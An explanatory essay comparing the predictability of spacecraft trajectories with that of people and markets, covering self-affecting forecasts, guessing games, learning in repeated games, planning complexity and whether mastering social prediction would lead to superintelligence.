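# Social intelligence, physical prediction and the route to superintelligence

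## The question and its two example predictions

Engineers can predict where a rocket bound for the Moon will be several days from now, yet nobody reliably predicts where a share price will be in an hour. Some people conclude that reasoning about people is harder than reasoning about physical things. Some go further and hold that a machine that mastered reasoning about people would be generally intelligent, or even superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The two claims need separate evidence, but both rely on these two examples, so it helps to know what each prediction involves and how accurate it is.

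### How engineers predict a path to the Moon

A spacecraft on its way to the Moon coasts with its engine off nearly all the way. To work out where it will go, a computer needs six numbers (three for position, three for velocity) and a rule for how gravity changes them. *Coasting Flight Navigation* (1969), part of the documentation for the computer aboard the Apollo command module, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

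d²r/dt² = −μr/|r|³ + a

The left side is the spacecraft's acceleration. The first term on the right is the pull of the dominant body, which is the Earth at first and later the Moon. Here r is the spacecraft's position measured from that body's centre, and μ is the strength of that body's gravity. The term a covers everything else, which between the Earth and the Moon is mostly the pull of the other body and of the Sun.

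When several bodies pull on a spacecraft at once, there is no simple formula for its path, so the computer calculates it in steps. It finds the acceleration at the present position, uses it to update the velocity and position over a short interval, and repeats from the new position. Adamo (2012), in *Earth Departure Trajectory Reconstruction of Apollo Program Components*, retraced the paths of discarded Apollo rocket stages with steps of 120 seconds, which would make 2,160 steps for a three-day trip. The Apollo computer reduced the computation with a method that goes back to the astronomer Johann Encke. The method started with the curve the craft would follow under one body's gravity alone, which has an exact solution, and integrated only the small departures from that curve.

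Errors in the starting values cause more trouble than errors in the arithmetic. If the starting velocity is off by 1 metre per second and nobody corrects it, after three days (259,200 seconds) the craft is about 260 km from where it should be. Gravity then enlarges the miss, because its pull depends on the craft's position. An error of that size is realistic. Adamo gives an uncertainty of 3 metres per second in each component of velocity for the Apollo 8 third stage, less than half an hour after the burn that sent it towards the Moon. According to *Coasting Flight Navigation*, errors in the starting values "soon grow to intolerable size", however accurate the integration is.

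So navigators keep measuring. The Apollo computer used its current estimate of position and velocity to predict a measurement, such as the angle between a star and the Earth's horizon. An astronaut then took the actual reading, and the computer multiplied the difference by a set of weights to correct its estimate. The weights depended on how uncertain the estimate was and how accurate the instrument was, so a good sighting could change a poor estimate substantially. Ground stations now do most of this work. *Optimized Trajectory Correction Burn Placement for the NASA Artemis II Mission* (Woffinden, Eckman and Robinson, 2023) assumes random tracking errors of 25 metres in distance and 1.5 centimetres per second in speed. These are three-sigma figures, which errors should rarely exceed.

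### Steering

Getting a spacecraft to the right place requires correcting its course as well as measuring it, and earlier corrections need a smaller change in velocity. Removing a 260 km miss takes about 1 metre per second with three days to go and 3 metres per second with one day to go. A preliminary edition of NASA's *Apollo 11 Flight Plan* (1969) accordingly called for making the first correction if it needed more than 3 feet per second, or if waiting for a later slot would raise the required change above 25 feet per second.

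Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, shows how little correction a good trajectory can need. Its planned path required no burns after the one that sent it to the Moon, but NASA reserved three slots for outbound corrections. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 3* (2026), the first was to last about eight seconds and change the spacecraft's velocity by 0.7 feet (0.2 metres) per second. Over the three days left before the flyby, that adds up to about 55 km. Controllers cancelled the burn, and NASA's follow-up under the same title noted that a later one could include any adjustment. They cancelled the second burn too, as Starlust's *Artemis II* (2026) reported. The third went ahead late on April 5 and lasted 17.5 seconds. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 5* (2026) then listed the next day's events to the minute: loss of radio contact behind the Moon at 6:44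 p.m., closest approach at 7:02 p.m. at a distance of 4,070 miles, and the farthest point from Earth, 252,757 miles, at 7:07 p.m.

Apollo 11 had four outbound slots for course corrections and used one, changing its velocity by 20.9 feet (6.4 metres) per second. According to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission (AS-506) Post Launch Mission Operation Report No. 1* (1969), this moved the predicted closest approach to the Moon from 179.7 nautical miles to 62.8, against a target of 60. The same report shows that splashdown, after more than 195 hours, came 31 seconds earlier than planned before launch. The crew and controllers had been steering towards that plan throughout, and had moved the splashdown point 215 nautical miles because of bad weather, so the result is less remarkable than it would be for a pure forecast. The landing on the Moon was 88 seconds early and about four miles beyond the planned spot.

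Even perfect knowledge of the craft's position would apparently not make the corrections unnecessary. In the simulations of Woffinden and colleagues, the allowance for all but the first correction was 3.63 metres per second with ordinary tracking and 3.53 with navigation errors set to zero. Most of the need came from other sources, including slightly inaccurate burns and the routine operations of a crewed ship. Orion, the Artemis spacecraft, vents waste water four times a day. Its air-cleaning system also disturbs the path, and the model's noise term for that system is more than twenty times as large when the crew exercise as when they sleep.

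So people affect this forecast only by breathing and using water. The calculation does not depend on what the astronauts believe about the trajectory. This makes it a physical prediction, meaning one about a system whose parts do not react to the forecast or reason about the forecaster.

### What a slightly predictable share price looks like

A share price will usually be close to its current level in an hour, so it is more useful to predict the change, which investors call the return. Such forecasts are commonly scored by R², the fraction of the variation in an outcome that a model predicts, from 0 for none to 1 for all. R² is very low for short-term returns, largely because traders have already acted on whatever they could foresee. It is still above zero, and the difference can be measured exactly.

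Suppose that forecast and return both follow bell curves centred on zero (strictly, that they are jointly normal) and that their correlation is r, so that R² is r². Then the forecast gets the direction right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If we rescale both quantities to the same spread, the return is r times the forecast plus independent noise. If we then plot the forecast on one axis and the noise, also rescaled, on the other, the cloud of possible outcomes is circular, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The forecast is positive on one half of the plane, and the return is positive on another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The signs disagree only in the two wedges where just one of the quantities is positive, which take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula.

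| R² | Correlation r | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 51.0% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 60.2% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75.0% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 96.8% |

A model that predicts 1% of the variation is therefore right about the direction 53.2% of the time. This is hard to distinguish from a coin toss on a single forecast, but it is valuable over many. Before trading costs, someone who places 100 independent bets of equal size at even odds, each with this chance of winning, has about a 70% chance of coming out ahead. With 1,000 bets, the chance is about 98%. Shares tend to move together, so independent bets are scarcer than this calculation assumes.

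*Collective Awareness* (2018), an essay by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer with a reply by the philosopher and economist Don Ross, describes one such business. Farmer co-founded the trading firm Prediction Company, which forecast the small movements specific to individual shares, about a month ahead, rather than the big market movements. The forecasts were "far from perfect", he writes, but the firm made many independent bets and earned steady profits.

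So it is too strong to say that nobody can predict share prices. Saying that engineers can predict where the rocket will be also leaves out that they can use thrusters to correct its course. A trader whose forecast starts to go wrong can sell, but ordinarily cannot push the price back to the forecast.

### Where the contrast comes from

The oldest version is attributed to Isaac Newton, who supposedly said that he could calculate the motions of the heavenly bodies, but not the madness of people. The quotation site WIST traces it to notes that the anecdote collector Joseph Spence made in 1756, almost thirty years after Newton's death. The notes were published in 1820. In the story, which Spence got from a Lord Radnor, someone asks Newton how long South Sea stock will go on rising, and he answers "that he could not calculate the madness of the people". Spence's account doesn't mention heavenly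 bodies. A version with "erratic bodies" appears in a church quarterly in 1850, and later variants mention the planets and stars.

The attribution is weak even for the short form, and the half that contrasts astronomy with crowds looks like a later addition. But if Radnor's story is true, Newton's original remark was about the question discussed here, where a share price would go next, and he made it before the crash. In the popular version, he said it after losing £20,000.

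The best-known modern version is by Duncan Watts, a sociologist who trained in physics. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Paradox Of Common Sense*, he observes that politicians and marketers treat their problems as "not rocket science", when we are "much better at rocket science than managing the economy" or predicting how many copies a book will sell. He made the same point in a talk reported in Financial Access Initiative's *We're actually pretty good at rocket science*.

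Watts asked why social problems feel easy; he was not discussing machines or intelligence in general. His answer in *New Scientist*, summarised in Social Science Space's *The human paradox that is common sense* (2011), was that common sense can explain a piece of behaviour and its opposite equally well. The Financial Access Initiative gives another example. It once seemed obvious that aid agencies should give mosquito nets away, and later that they should sell them, since people value what they pay for. A randomised trial among women at prenatal clinics in Kenya then found that charging even a very small price reduced take-up, and this too seemed obvious afterwards. This is good evidence that people overrate their understanding of other people, but much weaker evidence about how well a careful predictor with good data could do.

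Farmer makes a comparison similar to that of the rocket and the share price. He contrasts celestial mechanics, which lets us calculate an asteroid's path and send a rocket to deflect it, with economics, which he calls "a lot harder than physics because people can think". People who hear an economic forecast may act on it and so make it false. His main example of failure is less clear-cut evidence for this difference. In 2006, economists at the New York Fed used the leading forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 20% fall in house prices, and the estimate was too small by a factor of twenty. But Farmer attributes the error to the model's lack of a banking system, which economists could add and, he says, have since begun to.

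### What "social intelligence" and "harder" mean

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage people and to act wisely toward them, from skill with ideas and skill with objects. Later psychologists have mostly divided it into components such as reading faces and tone of voice, remembering people, working out what they think and want, knowing the conventions of a situation, and using all this to achieve a goal. A person can be good at some of these and poor at others. A perceptive novelist, for example, may be a bad negotiator. A broader definition, which also fits machines, is the ability to understand, predict and influence other agents.

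Theory of mind is the narrower ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others in order to predict what they will do. A girl uses it when she moves her brother's chocolate from the cupboard to a drawer and expects him to look in the cupboard. General intelligence is competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including new ones. A superintelligence would have that breadth and would far outperform the best humans at almost everything.

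"Harder" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because people use it for at least four different things.

It can mean that current forecasts have larger errors. The rocket and share price examples show this much directly, subject to the reservation about steering.

It can mean that a good answer takes more computation. The rules of chess are fully known, but playing out a position to the end means following an enormous number of lines. Reasoning about what a rival expects you to expect may take a lot of computation in a similar way.

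It can also mean that a forecaster needs more data. For example, when Farmer was a student, he and his friend Norman Packard took a wearable computer into a casino and predicted the roulette wheel well enough to make a profit, while the same spins were pure chance to the other gamblers.

Finally, it can mean that the skill ceiling, the best performance that any amount of ability could reach, is lower. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain of nothing. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* quotes him and argues that chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow very fast, limit what even a superintelligence could do. People may impose a different kind of ceiling, because if they do not repeat their own answers, no one should expect a model to match all of them. Joon Sung Park, whose company Simile sells simulations of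 people, says in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* that his team's simulations predicted people's behaviour 85% as accurately as the people replicated it themselves.

### Two claims, and how they bear on each other

The claim that people are harder to predict than physical things could be true in one of these senses and false in another, and the difference matters a great deal to the claim about superintelligence. If predicting people takes a lot of computation and knowledge, a machine that did it superbly would have to be capable in many other ways too. That conclusion does not follow if people are hard to predict because even the best possible predictions are often wrong. If nobody could ever do better than 54% at predicting the direction of a share price over the next hour, a machine that reached 54% would have mastered the task, and it might be good at nothing else. The share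 price is the favourite example of how hard people are to predict, but this limit on accuracy may make it a poor example of a task that leads to superintelligence.

The claim about superintelligence also doesn't need people to be especially unpredictable. According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. He traces the "human intelligence explosion" to the time when people began to live and cooperate in societies. On this view, social life could have built general intelligence even if each neighbour was fairly easy to predict. His definition partly accounts for this conclusion, since it is nearly the definition of social intelligence without the reference to other agents. He credits achievements such as organ transplants and trips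 to the Moon to groups whose members specialise and model one another, and says that no individual could manage them.

"Leads to" is also ambiguous. It may mean a machine that had mastered social prediction would already have to be generally intelligent, because people think about everything, and predicting what an engineer will do requires some knowledge of engineering. Or it may mean that training a machine on social tasks is a practical way to produce general intelligence. The first claim could be true and the second false if other kinds of training produced general intelligence sooner.

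Park doubts that progress toward one of the two goals is progress toward the other. He says that the leading AI companies' models keep improving at problems with objective answers, while their ability to simulate people has more or less levelled off. He wants his own models to be "as human as possible" and sees no need for them to be superhuman. He has a product to sell based on that difference, so his word alone should not settle the matter. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether the models that are best at mathematics and programming are also the best at predicting what people will do.

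## The case that predicting people is harder

The best argument that people are harder to predict than physical things starts from the fact that people, unlike spacecraft, have expectations, including about the forecaster and each other, and act on them. The argument does not depend on how large today's prediction errors are. Its proponents point to four difficulties: people react to forecasts, they try to out-guess one another, they learn while others are learning about them, and planning around them can take vastly more computation.

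### Forecasts that people react to

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, and illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can get a boat to the Continent. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, sees the train leave and hires another to follow it. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty is just as clever, so he will foresee this and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. Any firm prediction of where Holmes gets off becomes false once both men know it.

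Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end the chain. The solution he later published with the mathematician John von Neumann has both men choose at random, so it predicts only the odds of each choice. With the payoffs Morgenstern and von Neumann assumed, Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time.

A published economic forecast can run into the same problem, because the people it is about can read it and react. A forecast that changes the outcome in this way is self-affecting. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, replied that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same argument that year about commodity prices.

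Suppose a private poll puts a candidate at 60% in a two-way race, but some of her supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so announcing a share p yields a vote of 0.6 − 0.2p. If the forecaster announces 60%, the candidate gets 48% and loses. The forecaster can find a forecast that stays correct after it is announced by solving p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which gives 50%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because announcing 50% produces a vote of 50%.

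A square graph shows why this works more generally. The horizontal axis is the announcement and the vertical axis is the resulting vote, both running from 0 to 100%. The voters' reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announcement equals the vote and is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the reaction only needs to be continuous and bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions", meaning forecasts that nobody announces.

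This refutes the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it doesn't make them easy. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast, and the correct announcement is different for each level of belief. If voters in the example respond half as strongly as the forecaster thinks, the vote is 0.6 − 0.1p. Announcing 50% then produces 55%, and the correct announcement would have been about 54.5%.

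A correct forecast may also not exist. Suppose voters care only about who is ahead, so that announcing 50% or more for a candidate produces 45%, and announcing less produces 55%. Every announcement is then wrong. (Because votes come in whole numbers, the result always changes in jumps as the announcement changes, but in a large electorate that reacts gradually, the jumps are too small to matter.) Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

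Forecasters who get repeated attempts can sometimes find the fixed point by trial and error. In the original example, announcing 60% gives 48%, announcing 48% gives 50.4%, and announcing 50.4% gives 49.9%. Each error is a fifth the size of the last. But if people react so strongly that raising the announcement by one point lowers the outcome by more than one point, each correction overshoots by more than the one before.

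The effect of a public forecast also depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from "trackers", who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, a group with a significant share of hermits settles at a stable outcome as people learn from their errors. A forecaster who could predict that outcome privately can also announce it correctly, even without knowing how widely people will believe it. Among trackers, the outcome depends on whether people believe the forecast. If everyone believes a forecast that a bank will fail, the bank can fail even though it would otherwise have survived.

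Machines can react to forecasts as well. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's argument that self-affecting predictions also occur in the natural sciences, as in an automatic fire-control system. Apollo 11's course correction is similar if we count the controllers as part of the system. The forecast that the spacecraft would pass too far from the Moon led to an engine burn that made the forecast false. But engineers know how a spacecraft will respond to a course correction because they designed it, whereas a pollster has to estimate how voters will react to a forecast, and their reaction may be different at the next election.

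### Guessing what others will guess

Investors have thousands of opponents to think about, where Holmes had one. John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that professional investment was largely a matter of out-guessing them. He compared it to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preference. Because the other readers are trying to guess the average too, you have to predict what they will guess, rather than pick the faces you find prettiest or those you think most people do. Keynes thought investors had reached the third degree, where they anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and that some went further.

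Economists study this with a simpler game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so you should pick 33. If they have all worked that out and pick 33, you should pick 22. If they pick 22, you should pick 15, and this reasoning stops only at 0.

A stricter argument also arrives at 0, without assuming random picks. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so picking a higher number makes no sense. If nobody picks above 66.7, two thirds of the average can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument eliminates everything above 0. Everyone picking 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

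Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with groups of students in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In the first round, the average choice was about 37 and the median was 33. Nobody chose 0. Many choices were near 33 or 22, as expected if people reason one or two steps beyond a random pick. The choices fell as the groups repeated the game, but they had not reached 0 by the fourth and last round.

Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who followed the argument to its end would have been 25 away from the target, while one who stopped after two steps would have been very close. The fully rational answer loses because it is the best reply only if everyone else is fully rational and expects everyone else to be. To win, you need to know how far the others reason, which you can't work out by logic alone.

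The winning guess also depends on who is playing. Suppose some players pick 0 and the rest pick 33. If hardly anyone picks 0, the target is close to 22 and the players who picked 33 win, but once more than a quarter pick 0, the target falls below 16.5 and those players win instead. A forecaster who understands the game perfectly could therefore get the winner wrong by misjudging how many players have studied game theory.

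More layers of reasoning do not necessarily help. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports results from a Russian tradition of research on "reflexive" games, in which players hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. In one class of two-person games, no rational player needs to go beyond the second rank of reasoning. The paper also reports that, under a certain condition, infinitely deep structures of belief can make any allowed action an equilibrium. In that case, knowing that the players reason without limit does not help a forecaster predict what they will do.

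An hourly share price is hard to predict because the price an hour from now depends on what traders will then expect other traders to pay. But Nagel's results are rather encouraging for a forecaster who studies people instead of solving the game. Most of her players stopped after a step or two of reasoning, and a prediction based on that would have done well.

### Learning about someone who is learning about you

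Foster and Young (2001) showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, however often they play.

Their example is matching pennies. Once a day, A and B each turn a coin heads up or tails up without showing the other. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. The prizes are treats such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, so neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome.

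Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails. A predicts tails next, so A plays tails. If B is also a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. One of them will be wrong whenever their predictions lead both to choose a definite side. For both to predict well, at least one must choose at random, and the other must know roughly what the odds are.

But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, say, the options are worth the same to B only if her tastes for the four treats satisfy an exact equation. If those tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of that is zero. It stays zero on later days, because only finitely many histories are possible up to any given day, so B has only finitely many possible predictions. This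 simple version of the argument assumes that players ignore the future. Foster and Young credit it to the economist James Jordan and extend it to players who plan ahead, which takes a much longer proof.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Two players repeat a finite zero-sum game forever, and every equilibrium of the original game gives each action some probability.
- A small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff, and players know only their own payoffs.
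- The players are perfectly rational, give later payoffs less weight, and learn only from the actions they observe.

If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities does not shrink to zero. Play also does not come close to equilibrium. The result holds for every learning rule and any starting beliefs. Foster and Young write in the published abstract that the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

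That is a strong result, but it applies to the players' predictions about each other. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. Under one simple learning rule, for example, the long-run frequencies of play approach the equilibrium even though the players do not learn to predict each other. The result also assumes that players always take the better option, however small the difference. Real people are less precise. If someone picks more or less at random between two options she likes about equally, her odds are easier to learn than a perfect optimiser's.

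In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches an equilibrium, if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually use. They called this condition a "grain of truth". John Nachbar then pointed out how hard it is to satisfy. Suppose each player of matching pennies believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. The best reply to such an opponent is nearly always to play one side with certainty. So neither player is tossing a coin, and the true strategies are outside both players' beliefs.

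Adding more strategies to the beliefs creates a new problem, because the best replies to the wider beliefs may again fall outside them. Computability theory shows how hard this problem is to avoid, since for any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, another program can run the predictor and output the opposite. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) applies the same method to prices. If a trading program holds one share and then sells one short, a price that moves 10% against it each time goes from 100 to 90 to 99, and the program loses 19. Such a price path exists for every trading program that always gives a definite answer. However, each path is predictable to a trader who has the program that generates it, and that trader can profit at every step.

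Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a way around this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They gave the players a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. Kusum explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) that this is possible because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p.

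Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold where random answers are allowed, so there is no contradiction. This is the same idea as the pollster's 50%, with a probability in place of a vote share.

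With such an oracle, there is a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the whole class. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say it did not fully solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it, and they do so in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Leike and Taylor are among the co-authors). Their class includes every computable strategy, and players with suitable beliefs over it eventually come close to equilibrium in repeated games. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

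This result is compatible with Foster and Young's because Wyeth and colleagues do not allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails worth exactly the same, which never happens for Foster and Young's players. However, all players must share the same oracle, and it is only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can't determine how good the current one is. The result shows that rational mutual prediction is logically possible, but it does not provide a practical method.

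*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, 2025) extends the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore cooperate, whereas under standard game theory both should defect. The idealised agents, which again use reflective oracles, achieve what the paper calls "infinite-order theory of mind".

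*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) comes closer to existing machines by modeling a language model as a player that draws one guess about its opponent from its beliefs and replies as if the guess were right. Kang proves that such players eventually come close to equilibrium in repeated games, and simulations with a small open model in five games agreed with the theory. But the proof assumes the grain of truth, and it excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where players have most to gain from being unpredictable. Matching pennies is one of these games, so the proof does not resolve Foster and Young's example.

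### The cost of planning around others

Finding a good answer can take too long, even when one exists and the rules are fully known. Complexity theorists compare problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. By this measure, planning with others is far harder than planning alone.

Suppose a searcher in a building wants the best plan for a fixed number of steps. If she always knows the full state of the building, she can work backwards from the last step. She finds the best action for every state at that step, then uses the values of those actions to find the best ones for the step before, and so on. The effort grows in proportion to the number of states, steps and possible moves.

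Now suppose she gets only clues, such as noises. Her plan must specify an action after every possible series of clues. With two possible clues and two possible actions at each of five steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations and 2³¹ possible plans, about 2.1 billion. She can avoid comparing them all by turning the clues into probabilities about the building and working out the best action for one series at a time. This may take a very long time, but she can reuse the same memory for each series.

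In the last version of the problem, two searchers go in without radios. They want the same thing, but each hears different noises. There are now 2⁶² pairs of plans, or about 4.6 billion billion. The shortcut no longer works, because what one searcher should do after a noise depends on what the other would do after each series of noises she might have heard, so the planner has to make two complete plans fit together.

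| Who is planning | Complexity | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full information | P-complete | Time grows moderately with problem size (as a polynomial), though splitting the work among many processors probably doesn't help much |
| One agent, partial information, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but all known methods can take exponential time |
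| Several agents, separate information, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | Even checking a proposed plan can take exponential time |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the two single-agent results. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein, 2002) proves the third, which holds even with only two agents. These agents share a single goal and have no reason to deceive each other, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from their separate information. Conflict between agents can make the problem even harder.

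When people have different goals, the natural thing to compute is an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one if players may randomise, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that the problem is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this holds even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A typical one gives you the start of a path through an enormous maze. The path never branches or loops back to the start, so it must end somewhere, but every known general method may take exponentially many steps to find an end.

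Finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is also PPAD-complete, which further qualifies the 1954 reply. When the forecast is a single vote share, a forecaster who knows how voters will react can quickly find the correct announcement by repeatedly halving the range. But a correct forecast of many prices that affect one another may exist and still take too long to compute.

Perhaps an approximate equilibrium would do, where nobody can gain more than a little by switching. For two players with n actions each, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave a method in 2003 whose running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is much better than exponential but still worse than polynomial. Several later papers argued that one can't do much better, but some of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Mark Braverman,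 Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein (2015) relied on it for approximating the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani relied on it for related problems. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so those arguments no longer hold. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

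The new algorithms may also undermine Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 lower bound for finding any approximate equilibrium, depending on how much time they save. That bound assumed a separate conjecture, that PPAD problems like the maze take nearly exponential time. But one can rewrite such a problem as a 3-SAT problem of similar size, so a sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm would refute this conjecture too. The new algorithms remove reasons to think that there is no faster way to find approximate equilibria, but they don't provide one.

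The completeness results in the table and the PPAD-completeness of exact equilibria do not depend on the hypothesis. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete or PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, though most experts think they do. NEXP-complete problems provably do, so no algorithm can solve all cases of the two searchers' problem in polynomial time.

All of these are worst-case results. They show that some instances are very hard, but the ones people meet in daily life may not be among them. For example, a standard method called linear programming finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. Some questions about physical systems are also just as hard, or even undecidable.

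Predicting what people will do in a game also differs from planning the best way to play it. If finding a game's equilibrium is too hard for any computer, it is too hard for the players, so they must be doing something simpler. The forecaster then doesn't need to compute the equilibrium, but loses the one prediction that theory could have supplied and must find out which shortcuts people actually use.

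## The case that the comparison misleads

Even if all of these difficulties are real, the rocket and the share price are poor evidence for them. Over a few days, a flight to the Moon is about as predictable as anything in physics, while an hourly share return is among the least predictable things people produce. A sceptic can accept the arguments about Holmes and matching pennies and still ask how big the gap would be between physical and social examples that were alike in other ways.

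### Picking the examples

In *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, a post summarising their paper, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian give two reasons why physics would look more successful than the study of people even if both contained equally hard questions. They treat a discipline as a set of prediction tasks and score it by its best result, which they think is roughly how people judge a science. Physics is famous for its most precise predictions, and hardly anyone remembers the questions physicists gave up on.

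They call the first reason "rigid demands". A physicist who can't predict the motion of individual gas particles can instead study temperature, pressure and volume, which obey simple laws. If policymakers ask an education researcher whether a programme will raise pupils' future earnings, he has to answer that question, however hard it is. Physicists can therefore choose from more questions, so their best result is likely to be better.

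To see how strong this effect can be, suppose each task gets a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and the scores independent. A discipline's n scores divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The best score is one gap short of 1, so it averages n/(n + 1). That average is 0.90 for a discipline with 9 tasks and 0.99 for one with 99, although the typical task is no easier in the larger discipline.

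Comparing a rocket with a share price is lopsided because the share price is far from the best result in social science. Suppose two disciplines have 9 tasks each, and every task's predictability score is drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. On average, the best task in one discipline will score 0.90 and the worst task in the other will score 0.10. Two hand-picked examples can therefore differ greatly even when the disciplines don't differ at all. The share price is an especially extreme example because traders remove most of its predictability, which nobody does to the path of a spacecraft.

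The second reason is "fruit in the hand". Evolution and upbringing already enable people to make the easy social predictions, so nobody counts them as science. Suppose someone in a room full of quietly working philosophers screams and smashes a glass of water against the wall. Anyone can predict that the others will stop writing and look up in alarm, then go back to work if there is no danger. Herrmann and his co-authors point out that this prediction is more accurate than many scientific ones. In the model, removing the best of 9 tasks lowers the expected best score from 0.90 to 0.80.

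These everyday predictions seem simple only because people make them without effort. Describing the motion of the Earth, Moon, Sun and a spacecraft takes 28 numbers, because each body needs one for its mass and six for its position and velocity. The first neural networks known for recognising faces accurately had just over 100 million parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the parameters store general knowledge about faces, while the 28 numbers describe one situation and leave out the law of gravity. It also doesn't support the idea that people are inherently easy to predict, which the paper doesn't claim.

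They also see only about a 50% chance that the two effects explain more than 1% of the variation in predictive success between disciplines, and a chance far below 1% that the effects explain more than half of it.

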